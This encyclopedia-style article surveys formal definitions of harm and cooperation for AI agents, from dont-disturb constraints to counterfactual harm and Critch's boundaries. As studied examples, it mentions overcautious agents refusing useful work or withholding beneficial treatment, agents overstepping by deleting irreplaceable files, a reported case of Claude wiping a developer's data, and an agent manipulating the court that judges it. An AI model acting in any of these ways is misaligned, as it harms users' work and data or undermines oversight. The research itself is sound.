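# Formal specification of non-harmful and cooperative values for artificial agents

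## What a formal definition of harmlessness or cooperation has to state

The formal specification of non-harmful and cooperative values is a line of artificial intelligence research that borrows heavily from philosophy and economics. Researchers try to define, in mathematics or logic, what it means for an artificial agent to avoid harming others and to cooperate with them. An agent here is any system that chooses actions, such as a robot or a program that runs commands on a computer. The resulting definition, called a specification, is a utility function, a constraint or a set of logical rules that engineers could use as the agent's goal or as a limit on what it does.

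*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes two invented cases that show why someone would want a formal definition of harmlessness. In one, a construction robot ordered to fill a pothole does so, but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. In the other, a program ordered to bring disk use below 90 percent succeeds by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had copied to tape. Both agents followed their orders, which didn't mention protecting drivers or documents because a person would have known to protect them without being told.

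The disk case now has a real counterpart. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* that the developer Sebastien Guillemot had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for a script to clear out temporary files that other AI agents leave behind. During a safety test of the script, the model deleted Guillemot's data folder and a week of work, freeing 700 GB. The parallel is imperfect because the article attributes the loss to a collision between variables. This was therefore at least partly an ordinary bug, and a definition of harm doesn't protect against code that does something its author never meant.

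Weld and Etzioni took their title from Isaac Asimov, whose 1942 story "Runaround" set out three laws for fictional robots. Under the First Law, a robot "may not injure a human being" and may not, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". Obedience to orders ranks second and self-preservation third. The laws are incomplete as a specification at almost every word, and Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, used Asimov's own plots to show the gaps.

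"Injure" can be read to include hurt feelings, and in one story a mind-reading robot that reads it this way tells people what they want to hear instead of the truth. A manufacturer could define "human being" for its robots by skin colour or accent, and the law would then protect only the people who fit that definition. The inaction clause causes problems whether it is kept or removed. In another story, officials remove it because robots keep "rescuing" workers from brief and fairly harmless doses of radiation. Without the clause, a robot could drop a heavy weight towards a person, knowing that it can catch the weight in time, and the law would then allow it not to. Weld and Etzioni worried that an agent with the clause might turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers it could prevent.

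In some situations, every option injures someone. Clarke's example is two people in equal danger and a robot that can save only one. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives a more practical one. An autonomous car detects a stationary car that it will hit within 8 seconds, but handing control to the driver, Bob, takes up to 10. The car steers into the safety fence and injures Bob, but doing nothing would have injured both drivers much more severely. The First Law forbids both options and doesn't rank them. Beckers and colleagues argue that machines need a formal definition of harm because they lack the informal grasp of it that a human driver has. They also quote the philosopher Ben Bradley, who called harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing the concept.

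### Terms from decision theory

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the person or agent prefers. The owner of the disk might assign 10 to a disk with free space and every document intact, 0 to a disk that stays full, and −100 to free space with the documents gone. To get an action's expected utility, multiply each outcome's number by its probability and add the results. If a deletion command has a 95 percent chance of removing only junk and a 5 percent chance of removing the documents, its expected utility is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. Leaving the disk full has a utility of 0, so an agent that maximises expected utility runs the command. If the risk of losing the documents is 10 percent, the command's expected utility is −1 and the agent leaves the disk alone.

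A policy is a rule that says which action an agent takes in each situation, for instance "delete a file only if a copy exists". Policies matter most in sequential decision problems, where each action changes the situation in which the agent chooses next. Such a problem consists of states, actions and rewards, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. For the road robot, the states record the hole, the tar and the traffic, and the actions include pouring, rolling and clearing up. Suppose the designer sets a reward of 1 for a filled hole and subtracts 0.01 for every minute of work. Clearing the road takes 20 minutes, which lowers the total reward by 0.2, and the robot gets no reward for doing it. The policy with the highest total reward therefore leaves the oil slick where it is.

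When several individuals each have their own utility, a Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one of them better off and nobody worse off. For example, if two delivery robots are blocking each other in a corridor and one backs into a doorway, both arrive sooner. A welfare function combines several utilities into one number. If one plan gives two people utilities of 10 and 0, and another gives them 4 and 4, neither plan is a Pareto improvement on the other. The first plan scores higher under a welfare function that adds utilities, and the second scores higher under one that takes the lowest utility.

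### Causal models and a worked counterfactual

A causal model is a set of variables and equations that specify how each variable depends on others. A model of the highway might have two equations: there is a slick if the robot leaves without clearing up, and there is a crash if there is a slick and a motorcycle comes by. An intervention sets one variable from outside and overrides its equation, as when a road crew scrubs the slick away. This differs from observing a clean road, which could be a sign that no robot was working there. A counterfactual is about one particular case, for example that the motorcyclist who crashed would have got home if the robot had cleared up.

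*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway, so its survival rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent, so its survival rate is also 0.8. If survival has a utility of 1 and death 0, the treatments have equal expected utility, and an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to prefer either. According to the paper, doctors systematically favour treatment 1.

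To see what the doctors are responding to, let Y be 1 if the patient survives. Let D be 1 if the patient would survive untreated, which has probability 0.5, and let R be 1 if the treatment works in this patient. Assume D and R are independent. Without treatment, Y = D. Under treatment 2, Y = R, and R is 1 for 80 percent of patients. Under treatment 1, Y is 1 if R or D is 1, and R is 1 for 60 percent of patients.

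Now suppose a patient receives treatment 2 and dies. Would this patient have lived without it? The computation has three steps:

1. Use what happened to learn about the patient. The death means that R = 0. It carries no information about D, which stays at 0.5.
2. Intervene on the model: set the treatment to "none" and keep what step 1 established about D and R.
3. Solve the equations again. Y = D, so the patient would have survived with probability 0.5.

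By contrast, a patient who dies under treatment 1 must have had both R and D equal to 0, and so would have died without treatment too. Treatment 2 kills 10 percent of all patients (0.2 × 0.5), who would otherwise have lived, and treatment 1 kills none. Richens and colleagues derive the same figures.

The 10 percent depends on the assumption that D and R are independent. If treatment 2 kills only patients whom the disease would have killed anyway, the figure drops to zero. If it kills only patients who would have recovered, the figure rises to 20 percent. Survival rates are identical in all three cases, and researchers can't tell them apart with a clinical trial, because they never observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Anyone who defines harm through counterfactuals therefore needs a causal model as well as data, and has to defend the model.

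### The choices behind a definition

Most disagreements between rival definitions concern five questions: whose wellbeing counts, how to measure it, what baseline to compare it with, whether causing harm differs from allowing it, and whether the resulting rule is absolute. If an author doesn't address one of these questions, the definition still implies an answer, usually by accident. No proof within the formalism can show that the answer is a good one.

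A formal definition of harmlessness has to state whose wellbeing counts. Clarke observed that Asimov's laws do not recognise animals or any other non-human life. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for moral behaviour in agents that act over many steps, includes a ranking that covers animals. It places personal harm to humans first, followed by the number of humans harmed, personal harm to animals, and the number of animals harmed, with robots and artificial agents last. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe how Claude should behave has a broader list of harms to consider, including those to users, third parties, non-human beings and society, but does not rank them in this way.

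Measurement looks easy in the treatment example only because nothing but survival mattered. Real utilities would also have to cover pain, money, reputation and much else. Measuring how far people get what they intend might seem simpler, but an agent with that measure as its goal could do well by changing what people want. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, object to this measure because AI systems can reshape human intentions. They propose tracking people's long-term capacity to control their own futures, as a quantity separate from utility. Their objection seems right for any measure based on people's current wishes, but it doesn't show that agency is easier to specify.

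The baseline is the state, action or level of wellbeing against which an outcome is judged better or worse, and the choice of baseline can change that judgment. A patient who dies after treatment 1 is worse off than on arrival at the hospital, but no worse off than without treatment. Richens and colleagues use a default action as the baseline, such as giving a placebo or following standard clinical practice. Beckers and colleagues use a default utility, a level of wellbeing that may vary with context. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), a companion paper, the default for a restaurant tip is the customary 20 percent. A 10 percent tip falls short of that baseline but is a gain for the waiter compared with no tip.

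People can agree on every causal fact and still disagree about what to compare an outcome with. Beckers and colleagues imagine a patient who dies because a diagnostic system missed an operable tumour that a human would probably have found. The family compares the death with what would have happened after a human diagnosis. The hospital replies that the system is more accurate overall, and that the only fair comparison is with outcomes possible under the policy of using it.

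The choice of baseline can also implicitly determine whether omissions count as harm. If the default action is to do nothing, an agent that does nothing causes exactly zero harm, whatever happens around it, whereas a doctor who stands by can do harm if the default is standard medical practice. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) divides formal definitions into counterfactual accounts, on which a decision harms a person who would have been better off without it, and causal accounts, on which the decision must be a cause of the harm. Causal accounts can also count omissions. Beckers and colleagues allow the absence of an action to be a cause, as when someone breaks a promise to water a neighbour's plants.

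Anthropic distinguishes sharply between acting and allowing in its "hard constraints", a short list of things Claude must never do. Claude must never assist an attack with biological weapons, but the constraint does not require it to prevent one. Anthropic concedes that this has an unattractive consequence, since Claude should not undermine legitimate human oversight even to stop somebody else's attack.

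Finally, the definition has to state whether a rule is a hard constraint or a penalty. A hard constraint removes actions from the agent's options before it compares the rest, whereas a large enough benefit can outweigh a penalty. The agent in the disk example only penalized lost documents, and at a 5 percent risk it took the gamble. A constraint against deleting documents without a copy would have ruled out the command unless the agent first made a backup. Weld and Etzioni designed their own constraints instead of using a utility function, partly for computational reasons, though they accepted that constraints can express less. An agent with a utility function must look for the best plan, which in the worst case means examining all of them, while an agent with constraints can stop at any plan that achieves the goal and breaks no rule.

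A constraint against harm also needs a threshold for acceptable risk. Clarke noted that in many of Asimov's stories every action carries some danger to a human, so a robot that allowed no risk would be useless. Anthropic reserves its hard constraints for flagrant cases, where Claude knows that an action falls into a forbidden category or thinks it quite likely. A strict ranking such as the one in *MoralityGym* falls between a constraint and a cost. Lower norms matter only where the higher ones tie, so if a bruise counts as harm to a human, no number of dead animals can outweigh it.

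The earlier choice about omissions determines whether the agent can obey all its constraints at once. Anthropic notes that Claude can always satisfy all its hard constraints by refusing to act, because they cover only what Claude itself does. Asimov's inaction clause removes that option, so two people in equal danger can deadlock his robots. Refusing can still be a bad decision even when it satisfies Anthropic's constraints, so the company has Claude weigh harms against benefits in most decisions. It reserves fixed rules, which are more predictable and easier to test, for a few high-stakes behaviours, and acknowledges that rules can work badly in unforeseen situations.

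### Avoiding harm and cooperating

An agent can avoid harm without cooperating. If two self-driving cars arrive at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge and each waits indefinitely for the other, they injure no one, but neither gets across. Similarly, a program that refuses every request does no harm when harm is measured against a default of doing nothing.

Agents can just as easily cooperate in ways that harm others. Two pricing programs that keep their prices high together cooperate well, but they harm every customer. For this reason, Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to cooperate in some cases, and compares it to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters or an employee who refuses to break antitrust law.

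A definition of cooperation also has to account for the other party's choices, which a definition of harm can often ignore. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) separates failures of incentive from failures of capability. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. The players are able to cooperate but have no incentive to. Football robots that share an objective but get in each other's way have the incentive but lack the capability. A specification that gives an agent a stake in its partner's payoff addresses the prisoner's dilemma but does little for the football team.

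Pareto improvement is appealing as a test for cooperation because it leaves none of the individuals it covers worse off, but whoever writes the test chooses those individuals. The high prices are a Pareto improvement if the test covers only the owners of the two pricing programs, and are not if it also covers the customers.

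## Harm as a change the agent may not make

One way to formalise harmlessness is to list facts that the agent must not change. Harm is a change to one of these facts, measured against a baseline, which is the state of the world when the agent receives its order. The agent needs no utility function and never has to work out what would have happened if it had not acted. Weld and Etzioni developed this idea for planning programs, using two primitives, dont-disturb and restore.

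### Dont-disturb and restore

Each primitive takes a logical sentence C, which may contain variables. In the disk example, this constraint protects the documents:

dont-disturb( written-to-tape(f) or is-a-file(f) )

The variable f stands for anything in the agent's world. Replacing it with a particular name gives an instance of C, such as "paper.tex is on tape or paper.tex is a file". Let W₀ be the state of the world when the agent starts, and Wⱼ the state after its j-th action. A plan of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every instance c of C and every j from 1 to n:

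if c is true in W₀, then c is true in Wⱼ.

The agent only has to avoid new violations of C, and doesn't have to make C true. Suppose C is that outsiders can't read any of Gore's files. If one file is already readable when the order arrives, the agent may leave it that way, but it must not expose the others.

Restore is weaker. It applies only to the final state, Wₙ, and it gives way to the agent's goal, G:

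if c is true in W₀, then c is true in Wₙ, or G implies that c is false.

Under restore(compressed(f)), an agent may uncompress old mail files to search them, as long as it recompresses them afterwards. If the agent was ordered to uncompress a file, it leaves the file uncompressed, because the goal implies that result.

The resulting ranking puts dont-disturb first, the user's order second and restore third. An agent therefore refuses an order to free disk space if it can do so only by deleting valuable files, but it carries out an order even if it has to leave a file uncompressed. The formal condition for restore is a little stricter than the planner's behavior, because it allows only the mess that the goal logically implies, whereas the planner also gives up on any cleanup it can't manage.

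### Deleting a file safely

The planner builds a plan by adding actions, each of which achieves the goal or makes another action possible. Before adding one, it compares every effect of the action with every constraint and works out the condition R under which the effect would break the constraint. In the disk example, the planner considers the command "rm paper.tex", which deletes a paper. The effect is that paper.tex is no longer a file. This breaks the constraint if the paper isn't on tape, so R is "paper.tex is not on tape". The planner has four possible responses:

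1. **Disavow.** If the effect was already true at the start, the action does no damage and the planner can add it. But paper.tex exists at the start, so this fails.
2. **Confront.** Some effects happen only under a condition, as when moving a tray spills a cup only if the cup is full. The planner can then add the action and commit to making the condition false first. The command deletes the file unconditionally, so this fails too.
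3. **Evade.** The planner can add the action if it ensures that R is false afterwards. Here that means copying paper.tex to tape.
4. **Refuse.** Otherwise the planner drops the action and looks for another way to free space.

The remaining options are to evade or refuse. If the agent has a working tape drive, it archives the paper to tape and then deletes the file. The constraint holds throughout because either the file or its copy always exists. Each check takes little computation, since its running time grows only with the number of effects times the length of the constraint.

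For restore, the planner first finds a safe plan for the goal, then makes a second pass that adds cleanup goals. It also checks the cleanup actions, since wiping a counter can put crumbs on a clean floor. This can fail if the first pass chose an action whose mess nobody can clean up when a tidier action was available. Weld and Etzioni hadn't encountered this problem in the cases they investigated, partly, they thought, because most actions in kitchens and on computers are reversible.

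### Why the constraints never contradict one another

Ordinary rules about behaviour can contradict each other, and no algorithm can always tell whether a set of them does. Dont-disturb constraints are always consistent because they protect only what is true in the initial state, W₀, so W₀ satisfies all of them. An agent that does nothing stays in W₀ and therefore violates none of the constraints.

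Weld and Etzioni allow dont-disturb(P(x) and not P(x)), and read it as an instruction not to change whether P is true of anything. Under their formal condition, this constraint has no effect, because no instance of a contradiction is true at the start. Two separate constraints, one for P and one for not P, would have the intended effect.

The guarantee depends on the assumptions of classical planning, which are that the agent has complete and correct knowledge of the initial state, that each action has predictable effects that its description lists in full, and that nothing except the agent changes the world. None of these assumptions holds on an ordinary computer. If a disk fails while the agent is idle, files that existed in W₀ are gone in W₁, and the formal condition counts their loss as the agent's violation. A document that the owner saves after giving the order has no protection, because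 neither half of the constraint was true of it in W₀. And a planner that checks the listed effects of a script can't catch a bug like the one that deleted Guillemot's data folder.

Weld and Etzioni called weakening these assumptions the most important open question. They also considered adding an argument to specify whose actions a constraint covers, so that the agent could clean up after Sam, or after everyone. But the agent doesn't know what Sam is trying to do, so it might tidy away something Sam is still using.

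### Negative human rights as constraints

Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, also let an agent pursue any goal within a set of constraints, but they take the constraints from law. In their example, a robot without such constraints could achieve its goal of a clean house by eliminating the inhabitants. The constraints are negative rights, which protect their holder from interference, as the rights to life and property do. They leave out positive rights, which entitle their holder to something, such as education, because governments disagree more about these and because it makes little sense to require every AI system to provide pensions.

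Under one proposal, a behaviour accords with human rights if and only if a particular adjudication system, such as a court, would judge that it does. This avoids having to define "life" or "property" in logic and turns compliance into a prediction problem. Before acting, the agent estimates how the court would rule, using what it has learned from statutes, human feedback and past cases, including more than 60,000 judgements of the European Court of Human Rights.

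This should generalise better than a list of sentences, since a court can rule on situations nobody foresaw. However, an agent that needs a favourable ruling has a reason to manipulate the judges. Bajgar and Horenovsky consider this one of the main open problems with their proposal. One approach they suggest is to decide at random whether the agent carries out a plan. If it doesn't, a future, better-equipped court evaluates the description of the plan in a world the plan never influenced.

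### Critch's boundaries

In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Andrew Critch (2022) proposed boundaries as a key concept missing from utility theory. Examples include a cell membrane, a fence around a yard and a national border. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* defines boundaries formally using Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so that once you know their values, learning about the outside tells you nothing more about the inside.

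Critch defines a living system as:

- (a) a part of the world, with
- (b) a boundary that approximately causally separates its interior, the "viscera", from everything else, where
- (c) the boundary has an active part that carries influence outward and a passive part that carries influence inward, and
- (d) the boundary and viscera together make decisions that keep all four of these properties going.

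For a person, the active part would include speech and movement, and the passive part sight and hearing. At time t, the state of the world consists of the viscera Vₜ, the active boundary Aₜ, the passive boundary Pₜ and the environment Eₜ. The leak inward, which Critch calls infiltration, is

I( Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ ),

aggregated over time, for instance by taking the average or the maximum. I(X; Y | Z) is conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing Y helps to predict X for someone who already knows Z. If infiltration is zero, the environment affects the viscera only through the passive boundary. Exfiltration, the leak outward, is the mirror image: I( Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ ).

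For part (d), Critch introduces a decision rule, a function that takes V, A and P and gives probabilities for the next V and A. The environment is not an input, so the rule can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. The system survives as long as its decision rule still describes its behavior well.

Crossing a system's boundary wrongs the system when it overrides the system's own rule about what may cross. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, uses this test to judge when an AI system's impact is "too much", as when it moves a company's money without permission or destroys a park to build a road. Critch treats boundaries as more fundamental than preferences because different observers can measure the same flow of information but have to infer preferences from behaviour. Critch also suspects that colonies of living systems tend to develop standard ways of respecting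 boundaries, but calls this speculation.

*Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets* (2023) presents Sam Eisenstat's objection that a Markov blanket can't follow an agent that moves. The argument treats a blanket as a fixed set of variables in a model of the world. If the variables describe places and times, no fixed set surrounds a person who turns left or right depending on what they hear. A model with a variable for the person would solve this, but building one requires already knowing where the person is. A commenter replied that a blanket can be any random variable that makes the inside and outside independent once you know its value. The post's author agreed that the argument had made an unnecessary assumption, and gave the example of the temperature of the skin, wherever the skin is, but doubted that such variables would keep the causal structure that Critch needs to tell inputs from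 outputs. So the definition looks more useful for describing a person whom someone has already located than for finding people in raw physics.

In *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, Aguilera and Buckley (2022) raise the further problem that living systems interact with their surroundings so continuously that Markov blankets hold only in special cases. Critch requires only an approximate blanket, so the question becomes how much leakage is acceptable.

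### Who writes the list

Weld and Etzioni treat the list of constraints as an input written by whoever sets up the agent, so it can differ between users. One constraint can protect every file on a disk, but the robot that fills the pothole still leaves oil on the highway unless someone thought to add a constraint on the state of the road. Protecting everything doesn't work either, since most useful tasks consume something.

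Bajgar and Horenovsky propose that governments negotiate an international convention and amend it as views change. They expect the rights of animals, and perhaps of digital minds, to be added later. They also worry that negotiators would weaken the protections.

Critch's definition relies on boundaries that already exist in the world, but somebody still has to decide which ones an AI system must respect, since cells, people, companies and countries all have them. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), the AI safety researcher known as davidad agrees that the relevant boundaries are mainly those of humans, and to some degree of animals, plants and institutions. Davidad also agrees that other things, such as clean air and water, would probably need separate specifications. A commenter adds that property lines and municipal borders depend on local law and custom.

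Davidad's proposal to check AI systems against a model of the world relies on the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis. As quoted in *Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023), the hypothesis is that there is a set of features that humans can understand and that, if kept near zero, make existential safety very likely. Davidad expects boundaries to supply much of this set. They would cover violence and pandemics but probably not cancer, which takes place inside a person's boundary. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* contains a flat denial that any finite set of rules would be enough and a warning that following one could lead to a dystopia.

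### When every action breaks a constraint

Suppose an autonomous car can either steer into a safety fence and injure Bob, or carry on, hit another car and injure both drivers much more severely. Under dont-disturb(unhurt(x)), the planner can't disavow Bob's injury, because Bob is unhurt at the start. If the injury is certain, it can't confront or evade it either. It therefore doesn't steer, and the cars collide. The planner treats doing nothing as safe because it assumes that only its own actions change the world. Without that assumption, both options violate the constraint and the formalism can't rank them.

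Bajgar and Horenovsky take their answer from legal theory. Most human rights are principles, which a court weighs against each other case by case, as it does with free speech and privacy. A few are rules with a fixed order of precedence, so a rule that permits killing in self-defence overrides the general rule against killing. The right not to be tortured always comes first. They also want the agent to penalise worse violations more heavily, so that a risk of death counts for more than an equal risk of a severed finger. On that scale the car should steer. Rights therefore act almost as hard constraints on the agent's own goals, but as weights when they conflict with each other. Under the proposal, an agent that is unsure does nothing if that is safe, or asks a human, but a car with eight seconds left can't usefully do either.

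Critch's definition doesn't rank boundaries, so it can't settle the case. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that an AI system with only harmful options can still count as safe if it scrupulously picks the least harmful one. But the system needs a scale of severity to identify that option, and only the proposal based on rights includes one.

### Tiny risks

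Clarke points out that a robot allowed no risk would be useless. This problem extends beyond immediate danger because, as D'Alessandro notes, every action influences many later events, some of which involve expected harm. Weld and Etzioni do not solve it, since they assume that actions have deterministic effects. If the tape drive silently fails once in 10,000 uses, archiving the paper and then deleting it is no longer guaranteed to satisfy the constraint, and they set no acceptable failure rate.

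Bajgar and Horenovsky propose a threshold for risk that is extremely low but above zero. The agent can't carry out plans above it, and a penalty discourages plans below it. If the task can earn at most Rmax, and p is the level of risk at which no reward should be enough to justify a plan, the penalty for a violation is −Rmax/p. With Rmax = 100 and p = 0.001, that is −100,000. A plan with a 0.1 percent chance of a violation then has an expected penalty of 100, which cancels the largest possible reward. At 0.01 percent the expected penalty is 10, and the agent goes ahead if the plan earns more than that. They cite US roads, with about 1.3 deaths a year per 10,000 vehicles, as an imperfect guide to the risk society tolerates.

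The formula requires a maximum reward, which some tasks don't have. Bajgar and Horenovsky imagine an owner who wants as many happy descendants as possible. Engineers could compress the reward scale so that 100 descendants earn 90 and 1,000 earn 99, but this changes which risks the agent prefers. The owner might prefer a 25 percent chance of 1,000 descendants to a 50 percent chance of 100. On the compressed scale, the expected rewards are 24.75 and 45, so the agent would choose the second.

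Thresholds also let risks add up. An agent that carries out 1,000 independent plans, each with a 0.09 percent risk, stays below a threshold of 0.1 percent every time and still has a 59 percent chance of at least one violation. Philosophers have a similar dispute about human ethics. *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008) discusses a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A bystander can stop the skier only by shooting, and doesn't know whether the skier is acting on purpose. On the "threshold view", whether the constraint against killing an innocent person applies depends on how certain the bystander is that the skier is innocent. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, who devised the case, reject that view. But without a threshold, tiny probabilities of violating a very weighty constraint can dominate a decision, as the Stanford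 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes.

Critch allows boundaries to be approximate but doesn't specify how much infiltration is acceptable. A commenter on the davidad dialogue asks whether breathing out carbon dioxide near someone is a violation, and how much alcohol one person may serve another. Measuring infiltration in bits doesn't help much, because a little warmth can change the state of countless molecules in a body without harming it. Part (d) of the definition identifies the gravest crossings, since killing people ends their decision rules, but it is little help in judging lesser injuries such as bruises.

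### Consent

Dont-disturb applies even when the affected person consents. If an owner orders the agent to delete the only copy of a paper, the agent refuses or archives a copy unless the owner removes the constraint. The goal overrides restore, but only the person giving the order sets the goal. If a user tells the agent to leave a colleague's files uncompressed, it complies without asking the colleague.

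Bajgar and Horenovsky propose no rule about consent. A court would decide whether an interference was justified, and the agent would have to learn from the court's rulings when consent is enough to justify interfering.

Consent is central for Critch. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* describes two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. This crosses Bailey's boundary but doesn't violate it, as long as Bailey's decision rule keeps operating and itself decides to open the membrane. Consent can also be limited in scope. In *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, a homeowner lets an electrician in to repair a thermostat, and the electrician commits a violation by using it to send messages from the homeowner's email account.

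The mathematics for letting people consent to having their boundaries crossed is still missing. Davidad gives the example of a patient who agrees to have a surgeon cut out a tumour. An AI system that only protected boundaries would stop the operation, and neither the patient nor the surgeon could overrule it. Allowing the operation would require "boundary protocols", formal rules for opening a boundary, and davidad didn't see how to fill in their details.

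Deception is an even harder case because a lie reaches its victim through the ears, which are part of the passive boundary, and so adds nothing to infiltration. The victim's decision rule still operates, and the victim may well let the liar in. Critch counts tampering with a person's perceptions as a violation when it reduces their autonomy, but the formula for infiltration doesn't distinguish a con artist from an honest surgeon.

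## Harm as being worse off than under a default action

A car that steers into a safety fence and injures Bob, its driver, breaks any rule against changing the fact that Bob is unhurt. But if carrying on would have meant a far worse crash, steering into the fence left Bob better off. Under the counterfactual comparative account of harm, the baseline is therefore what would have happened had the agent acted differently, rather than the initial state of the world. Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, describes this as probably the most widely held account. In its standard form, an action harms a person overall if and only if that person would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it, and benefits them if they would have been worse off.

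The word "overall" allows for mixed cases. Someone who breaks your leg while saving your life has probably benefited you overall. Unlike many of its rivals, the account can also explain why death is a harm, since a person who dies in an accident tomorrow loses the good years that would have followed. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (Klocksiem, 2012) takes up five of the many objections to the account. The best known today is preemption, where somebody else would have inflicted an even worse injury anyway.

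Carlson's own objection is about the words "had the agent not performed it". Suppose you can throw a dart at either of two boards. Hitting board 1 wins $1,000, hitting the thin ring around it wins $1,200, and hitting board 2 wins $100. You can hit either board at will, but not the ring. Suppose also that a throw that hit board 1 would otherwise have landed in the ring, while a throw that hit board 2 would otherwise have missed everything. On the standard account, hitting board 1 harms you and hitting board 2 benefits you, yet you have no reason to aim at board 2. This happens because the account compares each throw with a different alternative.

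The formal version by Richens and colleagues avoids this problem because whoever applies it chooses one default action and compares every option with it. If the default is not throwing, which wins nothing, board 1 brings a benefit of $1,000 and board 2 a benefit of $100.

### The harm and benefit formulas

Suppose an agent takes action a in context x, and the outcome is y. Let ā be the default action and Y_ā the outcome that the same person would have had under it. U is the person's utility function. The harm is

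h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)},

where the sum runs over every outcome y* that the default could have produced. The probabilities come from a causal model and take into account what actually happened to this person. The max drops the cases in which the default would have been no better, so they can't offset the others. The benefit formula reverses the subtraction:

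b(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(a, x, y) − U(ā, x, y*)}.

The agent judges an action in advance by its expected harm and expected benefit, which are the averages of h and b over the action's possible outcomes.

For any number u, max{0, u} − max{0, −u} = u. If u is the utility gained over the default in one case, the first term is the benefit and the second is the harm. Averaging over all cases gives the paper's first theorem:

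E[U | a, x] − E[U | ā, x] = E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x].

The gain in expected utility over the default therefore equals expected benefit minus expected harm, so an agent that maximises expected utility will accept any amount of extra harm in exchange for the same amount of extra benefit.

In the example of the two treatments for the disease that kills half of untreated patients, let survival have a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, with no treatment as the default. Expected harm is then the share of patients whom a treatment kills but who would have lived without it. As calculated earlier, this is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for treatment 2. Expected benefit is the share who survive but would have died untreated. Under the same independence assumption, this is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for treatment 2.

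Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, which matches the rise in survival from 0.5 to 0.8.

### Penalising harm

To make an agent prefer treatment 1, Richens and colleagues replace the utility function with a harm-penalised utility:

V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λ h(a, x, y).

The parameter λ is the agent's harm aversion. At λ = 0 the agent maximises ordinary expected utility. When λ is above 0, the agent accepts an extra unit of expected harm only if it brings at least 1 + λ units of extra expected benefit. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

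A high λ can make an agent too cautious. If treatment 2 is the only one available, it scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, compared with 0.5 for no treatment. An agent with λ above 3 therefore withholds a treatment that would raise survival from 50 to 80 percent. The formula doesn't determine the right value of λ.

Harm aversion also differs from risk aversion, as an example with an AI investment assistant shows. Alice has invested $80 and expects a normally distributed return with a mean and standard deviation of $100. By default, the assistant leaves the investment alone. It can instead multiply the investment by any K from 0 to 20, make a trade that adds $10 to her return with certainty, or cancel the investment and give her back $80.

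An assistant that maximises expected return picks K = 20, so if Alice would have lost $100, she loses $2,000 instead. A risk-averse assistant, which subtracts λ times the variance from the expected return, does not make the clever trade at any λ. It multiplies the investment when λ is below about 0.0031 and cancels it when λ is higher. The trade leaves the variance unchanged, but this assistant penalises the market's fluctuations as if it had caused them.

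The harm-averse assistant never cancels, because cancelling costs Alice money whenever the market would have done well. Each unit of K above 1 adds $100 to her expected return and $8.33 to her expected harm. The assistant therefore chooses K = 20 if its harm aversion λ is below about 11.9, and makes the safe trade otherwise. The example shows that the penalty can separate losses the assistant causes from losses it doesn't. But an assistant with λ = 10 will still multiply Alice's stake by 20, with a 16 percent chance that she loses money. Richens and colleagues accept that a harm-averse agent can still handle risk badly.

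### The theorem on distributional shift

Richens and colleagues prove that no way of getting the same behaviour without counterfactuals works in every environment. For instance, an engineer could give deaths after treatment 2 a lower utility than deaths after treatment 1, but this works only as long as treatment 2 is the more harmful one.

An objective is factual if it is the expected value of some function J(a, x, y) of the action, the context and the outcome. Examples include expected utility, the rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning and reward models trained on human feedback. An action is strictly harmful if some other action offers at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. According to the theorem, for any factual objective, the way actions lead to outcomes can change so that a policy can maximise the objective and still be strictly harmful. This holds even if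 the agent retrains after the change.

The main condition is that the person's utility depends on outcomes. In at least one context, there must be a default and two other actions such that, for any two of the three, the best outcome of either is better than the worst outcome of the other. A patient who would rather die treated than survive untreated would break this condition. The proof also assumes that no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. If the objective is the person's own utility function, only the default and one other action need to meet the main condition.

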